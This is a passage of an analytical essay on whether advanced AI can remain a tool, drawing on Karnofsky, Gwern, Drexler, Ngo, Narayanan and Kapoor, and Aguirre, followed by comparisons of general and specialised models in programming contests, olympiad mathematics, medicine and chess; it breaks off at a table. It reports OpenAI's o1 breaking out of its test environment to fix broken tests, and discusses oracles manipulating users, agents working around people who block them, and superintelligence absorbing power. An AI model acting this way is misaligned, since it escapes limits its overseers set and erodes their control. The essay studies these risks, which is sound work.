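Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor reply that "humans are a moving target". As automation makes a task cheaper, the task loses value, and people move to work that AI does not yet do. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect a growing share of every job to consist of working with AI and controlling it. They hold that this would be true even with AI that others would call superintelligent.

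But supervision is also a task, and people can become bad at it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people and chess programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters were leaving most of the play to the program and choosing among its suggestions, and their choices still helped a great deal. From around 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings.

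Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so an AI's advantage over human supervisors shows up quickly. It would take longer to appear in a hospital, and the law might keep people in charge regardless. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a medical researcher's job includes experiments on patients, which society shouldn't and won't hand over to an AI, however capable. They think virtually every job has similar obstacles. That is a good reason to expect some work to remain with people, but it doesn't show that there would be enough of it, or that a person who formally approves an AI's decisions would contribute more than chess players do when they supervise an engine.

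The disagreement is over the second premise. If new tasks keep appearing faster than AI can learn them, displaced workers will be able to move into new work, as they did after earlier waves of automation. That adjustment has depended on a delay between the appearance of a new job and its automation, which a system that learned new jobs as fast as a person would remove.

### Whether a tool can stay a tool

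In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AGI. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, by GiveWell's co-executive director (Karnofsky, 2012), complained that the institute simply assumed an AGI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but only scores the options and displays the best one. He can change the settings or ignore the result, and the software has no reason to trick him.

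Karnofsky expressed the difference between an agent and a tool as two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely consequences and other options that score well. Programmers can always choose to build the tool if they can separate the calculation from the execution, which Karnofsky thought was possible in most or all modern software. A "tool-AGI" would have the breadth of an AGI but would only report. He distinguished it from an "oracle", which in the institute's discussions was an agent that people confined and questioned.

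Gwern's reply doesn't deny that someone could build a tool-AGI. It concerns what people would do next:

1. People want results, and advice is only a means to them.
2. A system that acts on its own conclusions gets results faster than one that waits for a person, and can learn more from what happens.
3. Competition will therefore push people to replace tools with agents.

The economic half of this argument rests on Amdahl's law, which describes how much a process can gain from speeding up one part of it. Suppose an AI spends nine hours on a job and a person spends one hour checking it. The check takes 10% of the total time, so removing it would save little. If better software cuts the nine hours to one, the check takes half the time. If it cuts them to six minutes, the check takes about 91%, and removing the person would make the whole process eleven times as fast. So the faster the AI gets,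 the greater the speedup its owner forgoes by keeping it a tool that a person must check. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, where a human overseer who accounted for half the delay would prevent the firm from ever doubling its speed.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose which examples to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a question. In clinical trials, for example, researchers who check results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Gwern adds what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always imitate a tool by taking no action.

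That proof compares only the best possible systems, and it assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It doesn't show that an agent would be cheaper to train or easier to control. Gwern also stretches the word "action" to cover attention mechanisms, which give some parts of a neural network's input more weight than others. A route planner could contain many attention mechanisms and still only display routes.

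Drexler makes the best objection to the economic half of the argument by separating tactical decisions from strategic ones. Seconds matter in tactical decisions, such as trading shares or firing a missile defence. Strategic decisions, such as whether a company should enter a new market, are much less urgent. Because the stakes are higher and people have time to judge an AI's advice, the incentive to hand over these decisions is weak. Narayanan and Kapoor add that businesses have strong reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and that regulators can strengthen those reasons.

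In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI safety researcher Ngo (2019) responds to Drexler with the example of a chief executive. Once the executive can't improve on the strategy one AI proposes or the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The narrow systems would then merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. They disagree about how often human judgement will still improve a plan, which will probably vary by industry.

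Human review is also weaker protection than Karnofsky's description suggests. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a tool's summary of a plan may leave out a drawback the person would care about. People also check less as they come to trust a tool. Gwern summarises related problems from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. The search processes inside a sufficiently able tool might also find plans that are effective and harmful. The short post *Tools want to become agents* describes one such plan. If someone asks a tool how best to reach a goal with the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

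Karnofsky argued that a programmer reckless enough to build an agent to get ahead of rivals would also ignore any theory of how to make agents safe, so the remedy was security against reckless programmers. His argument may be sound, but it implies that keeping AI systems as tools would require enforcement.

Gwern was right on the narrower question of whether companies would build agents. Narayanan and Kapoor describe OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, as a "generalist agent" that can search the web, use other software, and do a decent job of comparison shopping. They also wrote at the time that it was suited only to tasks where mistakes do little harm. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains that companies try to make agents because users want them.

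The same page makes a stronger claim, that training an AI to be more effective also tends to make it more "driven". Its evidence includes OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. This shows initiative, and that a model may get around a boundary its users took for granted. But the model was still working on the problem people had given it, so the episode is weak evidence that it had a goal of its own.

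The distinction matters because the two kinds of system can fail in different ways. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a LessWrong post, contrasts something that decides to kill a person and plans how to do it with something that kills by accident or through misuse. A faulty route planner can send a driver into a river, but it won't look for another way to get the driver there if he turns back. An agent whose goal conflicts with what people want might look for another way to achieve it when they block its first attempt.

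### Machines that design better machines

The British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965 as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument for what would follow is short:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design better machines than people can.
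3. Those machines could design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good worried about whether a machine that could design better machines would be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A hammer can help to make a better hammer, but it doesn't work out what a better hammer would be. A machine that can work out how to improve on itself seems clearly different from an ordinary tool.

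Good's conclusion also depends on how hard each improvement is to find, which his premises leave out. Suppose the first round of improvement takes 12 months and each new generation doubles the speed of research. If every round is equally difficult, the next ones take six months, three months and so on, and any number of rounds fits into two years. If each round is twice as difficult as the one before, the two effects cancel and every round takes 12 months. If each is three times as difficult, the rounds last 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though machines are doing all the research. Good's argument supports the claim that machines would take over the research, but not any particular one of these outcomes.

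Narayanan and Kapoor object that research has bottlenecks that faster thinking doesn't remove. Developers may have to collect data from people or interact with the physical world, and computing power is limited and expensive. Researchers also crowd around popular ideas and neglect the ones that would lead to breakthroughs. AI was already automating a significant portion of AI research when they wrote in 2025, but they didn't think this meant that anyone could speed up the process without limit.

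Drexler's report contains a reply to part of this. If AI will eventually speed up all human tasks, it will speed up the ones that remain in AI research. Choosing an unfashionable idea is one of these tasks, so a machine might do it better. The reply doesn't cover the time spent waiting for experiments to run. An experiment that needs ten thousand chips for a month will still need them if an AI designed it, unless the AI finds a way to learn the same thing from a smaller experiment.

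Amdahl's law applies to research too. Suppose AI did a quarter of a laboratory's work instantly, while the rest took as long as before. The laboratory would work only about a third faster. To double its pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly.

The calculation is rough, since a share of the work is not exactly a share of the time, and researchers whom AI relieves of one project can start another. But it means that a laboratory could hand much of its research to AI without doubling its pace, so the lack of a doubling would not be much evidence against Good's argument. A growing share of AI work would not be much evidence for it either, because that share doesn't measure how fast the research improves the next model. If AI did 90% of the work, the pace would be a better test. The same arithmetic would then allow a tenfold increase, and a pace that had hardly changed would suggest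 that Narayanan and Kapoor's bottlenecks were limiting it.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow that they could be wrong about recursive improvement, and they want early warning systems for it. Karnofsky was calm about it for a different reason: he expected the relevant ability to self-improve to arrive with a strong AGI or after it, so people would already have a capable tool-AGI to help them. He also thought people could set the process to stop after a fixed number of rounds and deliver a new tool. That would make self-improvement compatible with tools, provided that whoever runs the process stops it.

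### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Drexler accepts most of Good's forecast. He expects AI to automate AI research, perhaps very fast, and to reach a superintelligent level. But he expects many separate services to reach that level, with no need for the single general agent usually imagined. He calls this comprehensive AI services (CAIS).

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Most services, such as translation, have limits on time and resources. Developing new services is itself a service. When somebody asks for a system that designs bridges, some services interpret the request and ask questions about it, while others propose designs for the system, build it, test it and monitor it in use. The resulting bridge designer is a separate product that doesn't contain the services that developed it and doesn't have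 to change once it is in use.

Together the services could do anything an AGI could do. Drexler writes that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained that he chose another name because people who say AGI mean an "AGI agent", whereas a base of technology is not inherently an agent. In his picture, agents are products for clients who want them.

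This argument rests on a distinction between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for knowing how to do things. The two go together in humans, but Drexler imagines an expert who can still solve problems brilliantly after a drug has left them unable to form long-term memories. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence when they train a system and then release a fixed version of it. On this view, Good's ultraintelligent machine combines a researcher and a product that engineers have good reason to keep separate.

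The separation would also help with safety. Developers could limit what each component knows and how long it keeps information. They could get proposals from several independent systems and use others to check them for faults. Drexler doesn't claim that the result would be safe. Advanced services could help criminals and make products more addictive, and combinations of services might unintentionally start to behave like an agent. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and expects that someone will build an AGI agent unless others actively prevent it. He hopes the world will by then have superintelligent services to defend itself with.

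Ngo finds much of this plausible for the early stages but doubts that it would last. His central objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. To write his own essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, draw on wide background knowledge and revise the impression as he went. It isn't obvious how to divide that work between a service for understanding and a service for writing.

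Ngo accepts that an AGI might have parts, but they need not be services. The lobes of a brain aren't services, because no one specified what each should do or how they should communicate. In simpler cases, machine learning systems trained as a whole had already tended to outperform those whose internal structure people designed. Many tasks also require the same abilities, so it would be wasteful to build those abilities again for each service. Something would also have to combine the services for each new task, and it would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans. This would make it look much like the agent that Drexler hoped to do without.

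LLMs are evidence for Ngo's position on shared faculties. Developers now adapt one large model to translation, programming and much else, whereas a reader of Drexler's report might have expected a separate model for each. The evidence from LLMs is more favourable to Drexler's position on learning and competence. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that a system built like o3 could acquire new skills from experience only when its developers updated its training, and that learning on the fly remained an open problem. Drexler's later update of *Reframing Superintelligence*, written with LLMs in view, still presents general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. That description can still apply if one model supplies most of the services, but the safeguards become weaker because two copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, which makes one a poor check on the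 other.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute how much would follow from building advanced AI, but they don't offer a different design for it. They call the atomic bomb an "anti-analogy" for AGI. The explosion of a bomb left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb affected the world at once. They expect that no particular level of capability will stand out as the threshold for AGI, and that reaching any chosen level will have no immediate effect on the economy.

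Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to change the economy, because businesses had to develop products, train workers and reorganise themselves. Some writers reason that a general model will face the same delays in each industry. They argue that steam power alone could not have caused the Industrial Revolution, since the Roman Empire had it and did not industrialise. Even during the Industrial Revolution, they note, annual growth averaged below 3%, and was remarkable because it continued for decades.

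This argument concerns the speed of economic change. It is strong against predictions of mass unemployment immediately after AGI is announced, but weaker against the believers' other claims. *AGI is not a milestone* acknowledges that recursive improvement might have some discontinuous effects even if adoption stays slow. Its historical examples also all involve technologies that people had to install and learn to use. If AI can do part of the installing and teaching, those examples are a less reliable guide to how quickly it will spread.

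Narayanan and Kapoor answer fears of losing control by separating capability from power. Capability is a property of the system, its capacity to solve specified tasks correctly. Power is the ability to change the environment, which depends on what people let the system do. They apply this distinction to a definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In that definition, they count proving unsolved theorems as a capability, but ordering materials and giving directions to people as powers that somebody has to grant. They conclude that people can choose to keep AI a tool however capable it becomes.

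The distinction between capability and power corrects a common mistake, because a machine can be brilliant without controlling anything. But some capabilities are means of getting power. A system that is very good at finding weaknesses in software can give itself access that nobody granted, and a very persuasive one can talk people into granting it. The o1 model's departure from its test environment was a small example. Narayanan and Kapoor know this objection and say that their longer essay answers it, along with objections about deception and arms races among companies. Their conclusion depends on incentives and regulation being strong enough to keep oversight in place.

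Critics have also objected to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people's wish that it were true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* makes a better point by reading Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over the next few decades to systems that could substitute for people in much of what they do. If that reading is right, he expects a result few people would call normal, and he and many believers disagree more about dates and dangers than about how far the technology will go.

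### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, also wants AI to remain a tool, but he doesn't expect companies to keep it one by choice. He thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means matching or exceeding human performance. Keep the Future Human, the website for his essay of the same name, says nobody should build systems with high levels of all three until developers can guarantee that the systems are secure. It recommends "Tool AI" to get the benefits without the risk.

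TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, an account of an interview with Aguirre, quotes him as saying that today's systems mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something" and that the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence is so far "uniquely human". The first remark fits agents such as o3 less well, because they take many steps after a single request. All three properties come in degrees, so a rule against combining them would have to state how much of each is too much. If Gwern is right about competition, general and intelligent systems will also tend to acquire autonomy, and the rule would have to counter that pressure indefinitely. Aguirre's later essay, which Keep the Future Human announces under the title "Control Inversion", argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it. He thus rejects the assumption, shared by Narayanan and Kapoor and many of the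 companies, that whoever deploys such a system will remain in charge of it.

Aguirre's analysis helps even people who reject his policy see what each of the four arguments depends on. The worry about testing depends only partly on generality. Breadth does give a system an open-ended range of uses, but narrow systems also fail in ways that nobody listed if the world around them is complicated enough. Gwern mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose automated trading went badly wrong before people could step in. Google Maps changes the traffic it predicts once enough drivers follow its advice, and can make the roads worse for everyone.

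Breadth matters most to the argument about new work, although the argument doesn't require a single broad system. Ngo expects separate services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system can do them all. A program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. A set of narrow programs could therefore replace the people in existing professions. Replacing people in new professions too would require either a system that learns new tasks quickly or Drexler's service for developing services, and either would count as general in the ordinary sense.

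The pressure to turn tools into agents was already strong in share trading and military drones, where the task is narrow and speed is valuable, so it has little to do with how general the tools are. A narrow agent can do great damage within its domain, but it is less likely than a general one to find a way around people who try to stop it, because it has little information about anything outside that domain.

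Self-improvement may not require generality. Karnofsky said in 2012 that the idea could apply to narrow AI as well as to AGI. Drexler observes that designing chips, inventing training methods and building benchmarks are separate jobs, none of which requires universal competence. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with Drexler on most other points in this dispute, say that AGI could arrive while recursive improvement was still far off, "or vice versa". A system that excelled at AI research but could not manage a shop or comfort a child would fail most definitions of AGI, but Good's argument would apply to it almost unchanged.

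## Experiments that compare general models with specialised systems

Theory does not settle whether a general system can match a specialised system at its specialty. Researchers have tested this by giving both the same problems under the same rules in programming, medicine, chess and several other fields. General models have often won, but not consistently, and in medicine two studies from the same month reached opposite results.

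### Programming contests

OpenAI ran one of the most informative comparisons on its own models, described in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It had trained its o1 model to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to success. OpenAI then trained o1 further on programming problems and added a contest strategy that its engineers had designed. This specialised system, o1-ioi, entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each. The strategy had four steps:

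1. Engineers split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. The model also wrote random test inputs. Programs that gave identical outputs on all of them went into the same group.
3. A formula ranked the groups, using a learned score and the number of failed tests. Engineers had tuned it on problems from earlier Olympiads.
4. The system submitted the top-ranked programs, starting with the hardest subtasks, up to the limit of 50 submissions per problem that applied to human contestants.

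In the live contest, the specialised system, o1-ioi, scored 213 points out of 600, close to the middle of the human field. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer model with more reinforcement learning and no hand-built contest strategy. For each problem, o3 wrote about 1,000 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that took the most computation to produce. These submissions scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o1-ioi had passed that threshold only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem.

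OpenAI also simulated contests on Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among competitors | IOI 2024 points with 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an earlier LLM | 808 | 11th | Not reported |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | Not reported |
| o1-ioi without its strategy | 1807 | 93rd | 156 (random choice of programs) |
| o1-ioi with its strategy | 2214 | 98th | 213 |
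| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th | 395.64 |

During training, o3 learned a version of one of the engineers' tricks. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second, slower program that tried every possibility, then compared its output with the solution's.

The result shows that further training can replace hand-coded expertise, but not that a general model beats a specialised one with the same resources, because o3 was newer than the specialised system and had more training. OpenAI also tested its own product after the contest, though it reports that the contest took place after o3's training data ended and that a search of the data did not find the problems.

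Hand-built strategies soon proved useful again. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems using gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. The method also grouped and ranked large numbers of programs. Many of the same Nvidia researchers then built a more specialised system for IOI 2026, described in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026). They trained a large general model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, on worked solutions to programming problems. In each of the first four rounds of its work during the contest, it wrote 200 programs per problem and submitted ten, and the scores guided the next round. In the fifth and last round, it wrote 1,000 programs per problem.

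The system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. Ficek and colleagues kept to the contest's limits on time, submissions and internet access, but no official supervised the run. The system had the same amount of time as the students but far more computing resources, using up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

Much of this apparent win for specialisation came from the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and can do. With a single attempt at each of the 2025 problems, the general model GLM-5.2 earned 66.0% of the points. Nemotron-3-Ultra earned 59.4% after training on solutions written by GLM-5.2, and the compressed version chosen for the live contest earned 52.8%. Ficek and colleagues report results in the full harness only for their own models, so GLM-5.2 might have scored higher still with the same help. Their specialised system also depended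 on general models as its starting point and its teacher.

### Olympiad mathematics

Google DeepMind (2024) used two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems then ran for days.

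A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Deep Think is a reasoning mode of the company's general LLM. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The Decoder reports that it used no external tools and kept to the contest's limit of four and a half hours per session. The president of the IMO confirmed the score.

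Deep Think had some specialised preparation for the contest. According to TechBriefly's *googles ai just aced a math olympiad* (2025), it had a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and general tips for approaching IMO problems. The two scores also come from different problems, so the seven-point gap doesn't measure the difference between the systems precisely. But the general model no longer needed the translators or the days of computation, and it could still do other tasks, such as writing a letter.

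The formal approach still has one advantage, which is that Lean can check a formal proof without expert graders. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that it has been difficult to verify the reasoning of LLMs that work in ordinary language. Graders can read the answers to six Olympiad problems, but they could not read thousands of long proofs a week. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) introduces AlphaProof as part of a search for complex reasoning "in vast domains", so even its builders had more than a narrow prover in mind.

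### Medicine and finance

In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested the common assumption that a general model could not match a medical one without intensive medical training. They left GPT-4 unchanged and varied only how they questioned it. Using a method they called Medprompt, they gave GPT-4 solved examples similar to each question and asked it to reason step by step. They also asked each question several times with the answer choices in a different order and combined the results (*From Medprompt to o1*, 2024).

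GPT-4 with Medprompt beat specialised models, including Google's Med-PaLM 2, on all nine sets of medical questions. On MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, it made 27% fewer errors than the best specialised method and scored above 90% for the first time. Medprompt required no medical expertise, so the comparison is good evidence that GPT-4 already had more medical knowledge than its answers to simple questions showed.

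*Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) tests LLMs on finding disease names in medical text as well as on exam questions. GPT-4 beat the other LLMs at finding disease names, including medical ones, but scored 71.3 on a measure that penalises both missed names and false alarms. The best model trained specifically for that task scored 90.0.

Bloomberg trained a specialised finance model, BloombergGPT, on a mixture of financial and general text. According to *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), it clearly outperformed existing models on financial tasks and did as well or better on some general ones. The same paper called it an open question how well ChatGPT and GPT-4 would do such work. The BloombergGPT result shows that financial text helped a model with 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in early 2023. It is a poor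 guide to whether a bank should train its own model now, because BloombergGPT was compared with the models of that time.

By 2026 doctors were using both kinds of system every day, and the question of which was better had become a commercial dispute. On 12 June, Nature Medicine published a study by Eric Oermann of NYU Langone and colleagues. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, three general models did better in the study than two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Within weeks, however, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that physicians preferred OpenEvidence to three general models.

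| | Oermann's study | Feng's study |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Questions from real doctors | 100, from a business version of ChatGPT | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Physicians who graded them | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Method | Scored each answer separately | Compared two answers to a question in their own specialty |
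| Better rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. Each study took its questions from users of one of the competing kinds of product, and doctors may well use the two kinds for different problems. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher who took part in neither study, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do the same, each study could be right about its own questions.

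In Feng's study, physicians rated OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than its rival's more often than the reverse, by a margin of 24.7 percentage points. The margin fell to 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, and was smaller among physicians who had no OpenEvidence account. GPT-5.5 did worst, but its answers were shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Feng and colleagues also made little use of prompts to help the general models, although prompts had made a large difference to GPT-4 in 2023.

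OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although Feng and colleagues are independent of the company and agreed the study plan with it beforehand. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and just over 1% completed the evaluation. The study's blinding and public data make deliberate bias less likely, but they do not correct for bias in which physicians chose to take part.

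OpenEvidence in turn criticised Oermann's study. Part of the study used HealthBench and MedQA, and peer reviewers had pointed out that the answers may have been in the general models' training data, so Oermann and colleagues added the 100 real questions. OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a rival product. Oermann told Spichak that they stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the rules required.

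Neither study measured whether patients did better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that patients do better with any of the systems.

Exam scores can no longer settle whether specialised medical models outperform general ones. In September 2026 OpenEvidence announced a model called Darwin. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives the company's own results, in which Darwin answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly, Claude Fable 5 missed about two (99.7%) and GPT-5.6 Sol missed about six (99.1%). A few badly written questions could account for differences that small.

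Products may also differ in the age and size of their models, as well as in specialisation. In May 2026, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues published *Medmarks*, a comparison of 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. General models from the large companies scored highest, but medical models generally did better than the general models they were built from. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also warns about differences in age and scale. Most medical models it tested did no better than several general ones, but because of those differences, this is not evidence that medical training fails. Specialisation seems to help a given model, though often less than moving to a larger one does.

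### Chess, protein structure and weather

General models have done much worse at chess. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and the best humans are rated at around 2800. *LLM CHESS* (2025) compared more than 50 models and found that OpenAI's o3 reached only 758 when set to reason briefly. In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), no model beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

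Newer models play chess better, though with some help. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro played 20 games against a version of Stockfish limited to 2200 Elo and came out about level. But Gemini chose each move from a list that Stockfish had prepared, so it didn't have to find good moves itself. Under the same arrangement, gpt-oss-120b, the general model that had reached gold at programming with a suitable harness, did no better against a 1320 Elo version than a program choosing at random.

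The kind of network that many general LLMs use can play chess well when it is trained on the game, so the weakness doesn't come from the architecture. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a Llama model trained on chess, whose developers estimated its rating at 2630, higher than the ratings of about 90% of human grandmasters. The paper also cites an estimate of about 1750 for the general GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model is older than o3, yet its rating is far above the 758 that o3 got in *LLM CHESS*, where a model plays by choosing actions in a conversation. The gap shows how much these ratings depend on the set-up. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites another way to reach grandmaster level, which is to let a language model search through possible continuations.

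In protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, unlike in chess, the specialised systems work with data that an ordinary chatbot doesn't handle. AlphaFold takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and calculates the positions of its atoms. GraphCast, another Google DeepMind system, takes global measurements of the atmosphere and calculates its state six hours later, then repeats the step to forecast further ahead. An LLM can explain either result, but training on text gives it no obvious way to do the calculations. These systems support LeCun's point that the successful protein models are specialised. They are weaker evidence against general AI as such, since the neural-network methods behind them have many other uses and nobody has shown that a broader system could not learn both tasks.

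### Small models and the cost of an answer

A specialised system can be worth having even if a general one is better, because it may be far cheaper to run. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* presents MedGemma, a family of medical models that Google built from its general Gemma 3 models. On medical images, MedGemma beat much larger general models. The smallest version, with four billion parameters, needed about a five-hundredth of the computation of the most expensive model in the comparison. On general tests, MedGemma scored only slightly below general models of its own size.

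Suppose a general model costs one cent per request, a specialised one costs a five-hundredth of that, and building the specialised one costs $50,000. The specialised model then pays for itself after about five million requests. A hospital network that sorts images all day might reach that number, but a clinic with a few unusual questions a week would not. Model prices also fall, so a buyer who waits may never need the specialised version.

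A very small model can outperform much larger ones if the task is narrow enough. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* compares systems that sort patients' online requests. MacBERT, with 0.1 billion parameters, did better than a general model and a medical model that were each about 70 times larger. The researchers had trained MacBERT on the hospital's own data but not the other two, so the comparison was unequal, as they acknowledge. The result is still a fair guide for that hospital, which has the data and needs to sort the requests.

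Specialised models can fall behind general ones when the work becomes more open-ended. In *PsychiatryBench*, the medical model MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of the general Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was among the best at classifying specific disorders. But on management plans, which require several steps of reasoning about a patient, it scored 81.7% while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.2%.

In Nvidia's programming research, Ficek and colleagues also trained a small model that uses only three billion of its parameters at a time. With one attempt per problem, it earned 48.5% of the points at IOI 2025, slightly more than the untuned Nemotron-3-Ultra, which uses 55 billion. Five rounds of attempts raised its score to gold level. But those rounds could require 1,000 programs per problem, so using little compute per attempt doesn't necessarily mean using little per solved problem. The small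 model's training had also used 1.2 million solutions from a larger model.

### What counts as the general model's own work

General models increasingly use narrow tools. OpenAI trained o1 to write and run code, and Feng and colleagues let all three general models search the web. An LLM connected to Stockfish, a specialised chess engine, would beat any person at chess, but Stockfish would be choosing the moves.

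A fair comparison therefore has to state which tools each system may use. Warner and colleagues first tested models on medical calculation without a calculator, and the average score was about 44%. They then gave a calculator to the models that could use one. The test without a calculator measures arithmetic as well as medicine. With a calculator, the model still has to choose the right formula and take the right numbers from the patient's record, which is closer to what a doctor does. Passing work to a tool is a real ability, but a different one from doing the work unaided. A system that combines many tools in this way begins to resemble Drexler's collection of services, with one model as the interface.

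Training also makes it harder to separate general models from specialised ones. A company can call a model general because it handles many tasks, while concentrating much of its training on a few of them. Programming suits this kind of training because a computer can check whether each program works and reward the model when it does. The same training that made o3 a better general model also made it better at contest programming than the system designed for the contest.

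Automatic scoring alone doesn't produce this result, because general models still play chess badly even though a computer can score chess games just as easily. Developers have probably had less reason to train them on chess. The Llama model shows what such training can do. So when a general model beats a specialised one at programming, this suggests that one model can be trained to a high level in several skills. Finding out how far those skills carry over would require testing the model on a job its developers had not prepared it for.

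## Tests that try to measure how general a system is

Comparisons with specialised systems cover one field at a time, usually one the developers trained their models for. To measure generality, researchers have either tested many abilities and combined the scores, or set tasks that nobody could have prepared for.

### Ten domains from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's, and scores systems against that standard from 0% to 100%. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs.

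Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people large batteries of tests and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version lists 16 broad abilities (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and formed ten domains from the rest, each worth ten points.

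| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
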